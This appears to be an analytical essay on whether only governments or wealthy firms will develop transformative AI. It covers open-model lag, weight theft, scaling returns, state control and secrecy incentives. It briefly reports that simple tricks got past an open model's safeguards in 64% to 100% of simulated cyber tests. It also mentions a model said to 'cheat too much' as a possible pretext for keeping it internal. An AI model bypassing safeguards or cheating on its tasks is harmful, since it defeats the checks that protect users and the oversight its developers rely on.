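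In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored open models on an index that combines many tests, then found when a public closed model had first scored as high as each one. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon is much richer than Kimi's developer, Moonshot, so money does not determine the ranking of open models, though Amazon may not have tried as hard.

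In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, had reported a lag about twice as long. It covered only cybersecurity, and the best open model in it was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November 4. The two figures therefore describe different models and different skills.

A test of the same Kimi model suggests that how far open models lag depends on the skill measured. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that Kimi did about as well in hacking tests on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. Kimi was therefore roughly five months behind in hacking when its weights were released, but only 64 days behind on Raschka's index. Closed models had made unusually large advances in hacking that spring, and open models needed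 time to match them.

However, open models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, towards the tests they know. The date of measurement matters as well, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in its first month.

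All these studies compare open models with closed models that the testers could use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release, the company has had the capability to itself for seven months.

A lead of months can be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.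 Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI independently found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

Defenders had five months to prepare, but a developer with less benign aims could have used that time to attack. An AI that speeds up AI research could make the same five months a much larger advantage.

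### Training spread over many sites

People without a giant data centre could pool their chips, but communication between the chips would be slow. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same model and combine their results after each step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, they would exchange about two terabytes per step. A fast home connection of one gigabit per second would take more than four hours to transfer that much, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

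In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than Grok 4's training.

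Training a model across volunteers' computers still takes the same amount of computation. A good gaming card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 20% utilisation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about three million cards running continuously for 100 days. Most of those cards also have too little memory to hold a large model. Volunteers could pool enough cards to train a useful model, but large companies can use the same methods to link data centres when no single site has enough electricity.

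### Theft of weights

A thief can steal even an unreleased model. The file of weights is large, but a terabyte takes only about 22 hours to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

The hard part of stealing an AI model is getting to the file that holds its weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level keeps out amateur hackers, while the highest has to withstand the best state intelligence services, with a thousand or more staff who can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery and read signals from a building's power use. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights.

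Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. The weights don't include the training data, the code or the builders' experience, so the thief gains one generation of AI and may not be able to build the next. Governments are the most likely to succeed in stealing from a well-defended company, and the claim that only governments or wealthy corporations are likely to develop transformative AI already includes them. Theft would widen the field much more if the thief published the weights.

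### Whether returns to scale will fade

Wealthy developers may also lose their advantage as extra compute improves models less and less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies whose compute grows much faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability.

The scaling law shows why this is plausible. With an exponent of 0.05, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute has a reducible loss 26% higher. When the leader's reducible loss is 1.00, the gap is 0.26. If both developers' compute grows at the same rate until the leader's loss falls to 0.50, the gap shrinks to 0.13.

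Recent experience gives this argument some support. SemiAnalysis compared models using a combined score from four tests. In 2023, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 and GPT-4o had 95.5. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it "surprising" that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead since mid-2025, given how much more compute their developers have.

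Convergence could take a long time, though. Halving the reducible loss requires about a million times as much compute, as the previous section showed. If compute grows fivefold a year, that will take more than eight years, or somewhat less if algorithms keep improving. The leaders could build transformative AI well before then.

A small difference in loss can also make a large difference in usefulness. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time does so 61% of the time. Lambert thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, a difference that tests made up of short questions could easily miss. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he adds that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users,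 and that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability. An open-weight developer has to keep funding models that others can use without paying it.

Evidence on whether open models are catching up with closed ones is mixed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trailed by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they could complete, but that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But closed models have since sped up on at least one broad measure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring higher than the earlier trend predicted.

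### Bergal's scenario

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thought this most likely under four conditions, some of which have held up better than others since 2020.

She first supposed that safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Nobody has built either, but today's models offer weak evidence for this. Developers have to add safeguards to a capable model, and anyone with the weights can often remove them. The evidence is weak because safeguards against misuse are only part of what would make an AGI safe.

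The second condition was that software limits progress more than compute does. This looks mostly false at the frontier, where the leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and still want more. The best evidence that it holds is that small developers have kept up on tests, but much of their success may come from imitating models that took a great deal of compute to create.

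Bergal's third condition was that individuals' compute grows quickly and that unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing methods than safe AGI. Individuals can now run models that would have led the field a year or so earlier, but they cannot train a frontier model, and most new compute does not go to them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, much of it in the data centres of very large companies.

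Her last condition, that organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, has held up best. Competitors have matched the leaders' public models within months. One of her reasons, the field's strong norms of openness, is weaker now because frontier developers publish much less. Distillation has partly made up for that, because a rival can train on a model's outputs without knowing how its developer built it.

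Bergal also mentioned a related scenario, in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world from unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards. The spread of hacking ability in 2026 looks more like this scenario. A cautious developer reached that ability first and warned defenders, and a less cautious one followed five months later. Many people can now use such a model, but it took a company with over $200 million a year of research compute to build it.

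### Which reading survives

The stronger reading of "only developers", that nobody else will ever be able to build transformative AI, has little support. Every capability that outsiders have been able to measure has become cheaper and usually available to many more people. The claim could still turn out to be true if the first developer used its AI to improve that AI too quickly for anyone to catch up, or used its power to stop others from trying.

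The weaker claim, that only governments and wealthy corporations can be first, still holds. Distillation, open weights and theft all start with a model someone else has built, so they cannot put anyone in the lead on their own. But "wealthy" has to cover more than the five largest developers. Moonshot and Z.ai spend far less than OpenAI and are only months behind, and a company like these could take the lead if the leading developers made a mistake or paused for a long time.

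To be first, a university group or a few individuals would probably need a much better algorithm that the leaders had missed. They would also have to keep it secret. If the leaders learned of it before the group had finished, they could run the same algorithm on thousands of times as many chips.

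## Whether a government or a company will be the developer

As of late 2026, companies build all frontier models, but a government could take over the work before anyone develops transformative AI. It could then classify the work and prosecute people who reveal it, whereas companies rely on trade secret law and confidentiality agreements.

### Who can afford it

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) suggested that only a state could pay for a crash programme to build AGI, based on what governments had spent on large scientific and military projects. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US output, because the government expected a strategic advantage from them. Scientific projects with lower stakes got far less. The table compares these figures with the 2026 capital spending plans of the largest technology companies.

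| Project or company | Cost per year | Equivalent share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory | under $33 million | under 0.0002% |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 0.002% |
| Large Hadron Collider (construction) | $475 million | 0.002% |
| ITER fusion reactor | just under $2 billion | 0.01% |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 0.06–0.08% |
| F-35 fighter | $16 billion | 0.08% |
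| Manhattan Project or Apollo, scaled to the 2020 economy | $80 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.4–0.5% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

The shares are based on a US economy of $20 trillion for the older projects and $32 trillion for 2026. Several countries split the cost of most of the scientific projects, so the United States paid less than the table suggests.

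The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than the $50 billion OpenAI alone expects to spend on computing in 2026. The Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing, which covers everything from fighter jets to satellites, was about $140 billion in fiscal year 2025. The four companies plan to spend about five times as much, though not all of it on AI.

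Each of the four companies now plans to spend at least as large a share of US output as the Manhattan Project did, so Levin and Maas were wrong to think that a programme on that scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector".

Their paper also suggests a way to tell when such a programme would make sense. Early in a field, extra money does little to speed up progress, which depends on theoretical insights from a few people. It produces rapid progress once researchers have broken the problem into pieces that many teams can work on at once, a stage Levin and Maas call the runway. They doubted that AI had reached it in 2020, partly because rich technology companies were not yet investing heavily in AGI. By that test, the companies now believe AI has reached it. Levin and Maas expected governments to reach the same conclusion quite suddenly, and to become less open and less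 cooperative when they did.

A government could afford to enter the race. OpenAI's $50 billion is about 0.16% of US output, less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak share. But a government would also need chips, electricity and experienced staff, which the companies already have. Governments that have trained their own models are far behind. Falcon 180B, which an Abu Dhabi government research institute released in 2023, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 took. A government in a hurry would have to work through the leading companies or take them over.

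### The forecast of a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction that the US government will develop transformative AI. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

He expected each generation of models to convince more officials, until a frightening demonstration made AI's military importance obvious. For example, an AI might hack critical systems by itself or help novices make biological weapons. The discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies could have the same effect. He expected the US government to respond slowly and clumsily at first and then very fast, as it did in early 2020, when it went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending more than a tenth of the country's annual output on the response.

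Aschenbrenner didn't think this required formal nationalisation. The AI companies might become defence contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

His most important reason is that a private company probably can't stop a determined Chinese intelligence effort from stealing its weights. He argues that this alone makes a government project necessary. He also thinks that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. Finally, he expects competing companies to race through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could give up some of its lead to work on safety.

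Good evidence supports the argument about theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels. But a government can help a company guard its data centres and vet its staff without running its research. The argument about command is mainly about who ought to be in charge. Only if officials come to see AI as a weapon while they can still take control of it does this argument support the forecast that a government will be the developer.

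Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*. The proposal was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year, according to the news site MeriTalk.

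The commission's plan was less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. A news report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, noted that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but offered no specific investment plan.

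### What Washington has done since

Two years later, the US government has no publicly known project to build AGI. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It uses the national laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI for scientific research, with help from companies. The commission has moved on to other concerns, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on how China collects data and how it is trying to control every layer of AI, from chips to models.

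Trump has ruled out nationalising the AI companies. When TIME asked him in September 2026 whether the government might take shares in them instead, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government already owns 10% of the chip maker Intel. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing one.

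The government has also started to evaluate frontier models, but in secret. It finished a voluntary framework for these evaluations by August 1, 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

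The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the US government's AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. The government responded in September with 132 pages of records, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He says the framework was revealed only "very partly". Secrecy can therefore spread from companies to the government even if the companies' ownership does not change. In this case the public lacked information about both the companies' unreleased models and how the government was evaluating them.

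Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that AI systems would learn to hack by themselves and that security agencies would become much more involved. But the companies haven't merged, and Congress hasn't voted trillions of dollars for them. His forecast still has two years to run, and he expected the government to act late, so its inaction so far is only moderate evidence against him. A secret project may also exist, but one on the scale of today's leading developers would need hundreds of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which would be hard to hide from suppliers.

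### Whether a state needs to control the whole industry

Governments rarely take over a whole industry just because its products have military uses. Electricity, steel, explosives and computers are all essential to modern armed forces, yet private companies make most of them, and the military is often not the largest customer. A government usually keeps only the last few steps secret, such as how to build a B-2 bomber, while anyone can study electrical engineering. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the state oversees nearly the whole supply chain. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that analogies between AI and nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

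If AI is a general-purpose input like electricity, an army can buy the same model as everyone else, and most of what it keeps secret will be the data, tools and plans it adds. But if the model can design weapons or carry out cyberattacks without these additions, the weights themselves have to be secret, because anyone who steals a copy gets the same capabilities.

Hacking has been the best test so far, and it partly supports each side. Claude Mythos Preview could build cyberattacks without secret military additions, so at least some models are more like weapons than electricity is. But the government left the model with Anthropic, and taking over the company probably would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing its own model that could hack five months later.

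A government that wants control may wait too long to take it. If the first AI to alarm officials can already do AI research, they may have only months to act before other developers build something similar. They would have more time if a weaker system alarmed them first, for instance by replacing large numbers of office workers. They could then take charge of the biggest data centres before anyone had trained a more dangerous model.

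Adam Thierer opposes state control on other grounds in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as shares or profit-sharing deals. In his view, competition shows which ideas work, because many companies try different things and most of them fail. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer would rather deal with the risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

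This is a reasonable argument about innovation, but it doesn't answer the worry about theft, and it has little bearing on what a frightened government would do. The American government's behavior is better evidence of that. It has already seen an alarming demonstration, and it chose to test models and discuss buying shares. Over the next year or two, a company with close government ties is more likely than a government to be the first to develop transformative AI.

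### The case for nationalisation

Some on the American left want the government to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to seize them entirely. He made the case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column from October 30, and in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), a longer version published three days later.

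Ackerman treats control of AI as "a sovereignty question". A few rich men control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction, which threatens people's jobs, freedom and possibly their lives, and he thinks that in a democracy the people should control it. He points out that some of the builders expect disaster. One senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman writes that outsiders can't see into the companies, so they can only wonder whether such people are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He proposes nationalising the companies under the Defense Production Act, an American law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. He would pay the owners nothing, unlike the French government, which paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s.

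The law would make nationalisation difficult. The US constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Nationalisation also might not make the companies' work more visible. Citizens would have a legal right to request their records, which would belong to the government, but officials could withhold anything they had classified. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, and public ownership could bring them further into it.

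Aschenbrenner similarly believes that such a powerful weapon shouldn't be in private hands, but he wants the security state to run the project and win a race against China. A government could do both without giving the public any of the control that Ackerman wants.

### Arrangements in between

A government can influence AI development in several ways without owning it. The table shows who would hold the important information under each arrangement and who could demand it.

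| Arrangement | Who holds the information | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The company knows how it built the model, and the agency knows what it uses it for | The agency, as far as the contract allows, and the committees of Congress that oversee it |
| State shareholding | The company | The government as a shareholder, with better access if it has a board seat |
| Emergency production powers | The company and the officials who direct its orders | The president's officials |
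| Licensing | The company and the regulator | The regulator, as a condition of the licence |
| Public-private partnership | The joint project and the governments that belong to it | Member governments, and their legislatures where secrecy rules permit |
| Open global investment | The company | The host government as regulator, and shareholders for financial facts |
| Nationalisation | The government | The legislature and courts, and citizens for anything unclassified |

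Contracts between the government and AI companies are already common. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These companies spend far more than that on computing, so the government has limited influence as a customer. Each side can also keep secrets from the other. A company may not know what an agency does with its model on a classified network, and the agency may not know about models the company hasn't offered for sale.

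A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits but little control. It could also create a conflict of interest, a concern raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). A government that profits from a company has less reason to regulate it strictly, and perhaps less reason to publish bad news about it.

Governments can use emergency powers to obtain information as well as goods. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to notify the government of very large training runs and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how easily a requirement can end when it depends on one president.

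Through licensing, a government could learn about a model before it exists. Belfield proposes that companies at first only notify the government of each frontier training run, and that later rules require them to submit a risk assessment or even seek approval before starting. Companies would also report on their security, and independent testers would examine each model before its release. Auditors would check for secret training runs. In one version, an auditor sends random chips a mathematical challenge, and a chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's methods stay private. Companies that refused to take part would lose access to advanced chips. The scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of these chips.

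The US government already controls chips in this way, but for a different purpose. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials can use the rule to learn where chips are and who rents them, but not what an American company is training in the United States.

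Belfield also describes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot project, absorb the remaining private projects as it grew, and eventually negotiate with adversaries. He thinks the partnership would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project under one state or one company. It would also let several governments ask questions about the work, though each would have strong reasons to keep the answers from its public.

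Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to leave development with companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would regulate these companies and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise them. In one version, foreign rivals such as China could own up to about 20% of one American company, which might make them less hostile and less inclined to race. Bostrom thinks the model's main advantage is that it is close to how things already work, so someone might adopt it.

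Bostrom also argues that a company owned by shareholders would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a project equally and nobody else got anything, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still extremely so.

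However, shareholders don't necessarily control a company or know what its AI can do. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while shares in a special class that could go to the founders carry 1,000. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose some facts, as MiniMax and Z.ai did with their spending on research compute. But investors wouldn't automatically learn what an unreleased model could do, and the host government would have good reason to keep this from foreign shareholders.

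### China

China's leading developers are mostly private companies, but the state has many ways to influence them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power are helping the companies sustain heavy losses. It also said that the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The two committees want Congress to act against Chinese models, so they have an incentive to emphasise the state's role. State money and broad targets also don't show that officials decide what a company like Moonshot trains.

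The Chinese state can probably find out more about its companies than the American government can about its own. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. This rule doesn't apply to systems that a company keeps for itself, but a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist the intelligence services, which gives officials another way to find out about them.

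The Chinese government has so far made the country's AI more open in one respect, by encouraging companies to publish their models' weights. But the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If it did, outsiders would lose their best way to measure Chinese developers' progress.

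## Why developers keep advanced AI secret

A company or government that builds transformative AI could have several reasons to keep it secret, and what it needs to hide depends on the reason. A developer that only wants to protect its methods can still tell everyone what its model does, while one that fears a shutdown has most reason to hide what the model does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI in April 2025, expects a project's leaders to fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown, and to prefer that their enemies at home and abroad remain uninformed. His list leaves out two more ordinary motives, protecting trade secrets and preventing misuse.

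### What each motive explains

Trade secrecy mostly explains why companies hide how they build their models. If a company publishes a better training method, its competitors get the research for free. Bostrom notes that even a brief period of sole possession can be profitable. With AI, the company can also profit by being the only user of the finished model. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, calling the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux said that Astra had made his team productive enough to move some plans forward by six months. He was praising his own company's product, but the advantage is plausible, and OpenAI didn't need to hide Astra's existence to get it.

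Developers who fear that states will steal their AI have reason to guard its weights and methods, and also to say less about its capabilities, because spies choose targets by their value. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI soon surpasses people in every important field. A hostile state that stole a system capable of this could quickly catch up if it had enough chips to run it. The essay predicts that companies will respond with much tighter security. Their own government is also predicted to want the AI for national security, and since large military projects are usually secret, its involvement would be another reason for secrecy.

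A developer that fears faster rivals has to hide its capabilities, and perhaps the whole project. A demonstration can show competitors that a goal is within reach even if they learn nothing about the method. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 and never tested one in public. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and no regional arms race followed.

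Fear of the public or the government gives developers reason to hide more kinds of information than any other motive does. They may hide alarming capabilities, any model that has them, and internal decisions, since a record of executives overruling warnings could be used against those executives. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who worry about going on trial for risks they took earlier. Companies may also fear nationalisation, and Bostrom points out that openness about capabilities would help a government see exactly when and where to step in.

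However, Kokotajlo expects a project's leaders to tell the White House. The President might shut down a project he first heard about from a whistleblower, but he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor if the project's leaders had already briefed him and asked for help with security. The same fear of a shutdown could therefore lead a company to tell the President about a project while hiding it from Congress and the public.

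Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold weights, restrict who can use a model and leave out dangerous technical details, but a poor reason to hide that the model exists. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview without hiding its existence. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, because many employees no longer think the strongest ones can be released safely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

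Safety concerns, such as the risk of misuse, can also serve as a pretext for secrecy. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could say its new model cheats too much to be released, then go on using it for research. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from honest caution.

### Why releasing models may become less worthwhile

So far, the leading companies have usually sold their best models within months of building them. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects them to stop as AI takes over AI research, because releasing a model will have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits for the leading company.

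One reason developers keep advanced AI secret is that releasing it diverts staff and chips from research. Before a release, a company has to build safety filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and involve its lawyers and press staff. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want and AI research doesn't need, such as making slides or animated videos. When AI is driving research forward quickly, the company loses more progress with each week of delay than it used to.

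If AI progress sped up, the gap in capability between a company's internal and released models would grow even if the delay before release stayed the same. Suppose a company always releases a model four months after first using it internally. If the length of the tasks its models can complete doubles every four months, the released model can handle tasks half as long as the internal one can. If that length doubles every month, the released model can handle tasks only a sixteenth as long.

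Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI will be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish in a year or two. If each new model then put another group of people out of work, companies might expect governments to react strongly to releases, while secret research would attract less attention.

The benefit falls because the first company to reach superintelligence could earn far more from it than from selling a little more access to current models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes supporting figures from a leaked letter by Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's investment fund. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. More than 70% of its compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that the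 leading AI companies' main business is automating AI research, and that they serve customers along the way.

These are an investor's estimates, and even if they are right, they show how Anthropic uses its compute, not where its money comes from. Without customers, the company would need investors to cover compute bills of nearly $10 billion a quarter. Patel's argument about rising costs is therefore more convincing than his argument about falling benefits, at least for companies that sell little besides AI.

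### Reasons to be open, and when they would weaken

The most obvious reason to release a model is revenue, but a release also helps with fundraising. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that investors care a lot about user growth, and that a secret product can't have 100 million users. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 after releasing the fastest-growing app ever.

Openness helps with hiring too. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to the most talented young ones, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that publishes can also compare its research with outside work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies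 they turned down, which he says then take more interest in the practice. His account flatters his own company, and it concerns openness about safety, which reveals little about how to build a model.

Companies can get scientific credit for what their models do without releasing the models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one example, and Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Anyone can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Companies that want credit therefore reveal what their models can do, but not how they built them.

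A company that wants to influence policy has to persuade people that AI is powerful enough to need new laws, and evidence makes this easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists informing the public about risks alongside arguing for regulation, and links to Anthropic's August risk report as an example. He acknowledges that critics have accused the company of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. However, companies can also show officials their evidence in private.

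Most of these reasons for openness would weaken as AI research became automated. A company whose AI does most of the research has less need to attract researchers. It can earn money from older or smaller models, or give a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms, limited access to better ones. It can show investors a demonstration under a confidentiality agreement. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives $10 billion to $100 billion as a guess at the cost of a secret intelligence explosion, within a plausible range of $70 million to $2 trillion. For comparison, private companies paid about $54 billion for the Gorgon gas project in Australia.

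Google and Meta would face the least financial pressure to release their models, because they can pay for AI research out of advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to keep selling something, though not necessarily their best models. Influence over policy would probably stay valuable longest, since a government could still stop a company that was about to win the race to transformative AI.

Companies may already be moving from selling their best models towards keeping them secret. In 2025, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* said that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. Mills now describes unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones. But Mills's sources attribute the delay in releasing them to difficulty in making them safe, so the delay is not clear evidence that companies have stopped wanting to sell them.

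### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Fear that rivals will speed up is the motive with the most developed theory behind it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. With two teams, the model has these parts:

- Each team has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
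- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is x − s, and the team with the higher score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values its rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, from 0 to 1. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

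The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of safety levels at which neither team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. The table gives the winner's safety level, which cannot exceed 1, and the chance of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | µ ÷ 2e | 0 |
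| Only its own capability, x | x ÷ (1 + e) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ ÷ e | 5/12 (42%) |

Teams that know nothing have little reason to take risks. If one of two teams lowers its safety by one percentage point from the maximum, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and if it won, its AI would now be one point more dangerous. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams take full precautions.

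Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.45. The stronger team wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, the weaker team gives up safety entirely, since at this level of enmity it considers a disaster no worse than losing, and gets a score of 0.9. To match that score, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

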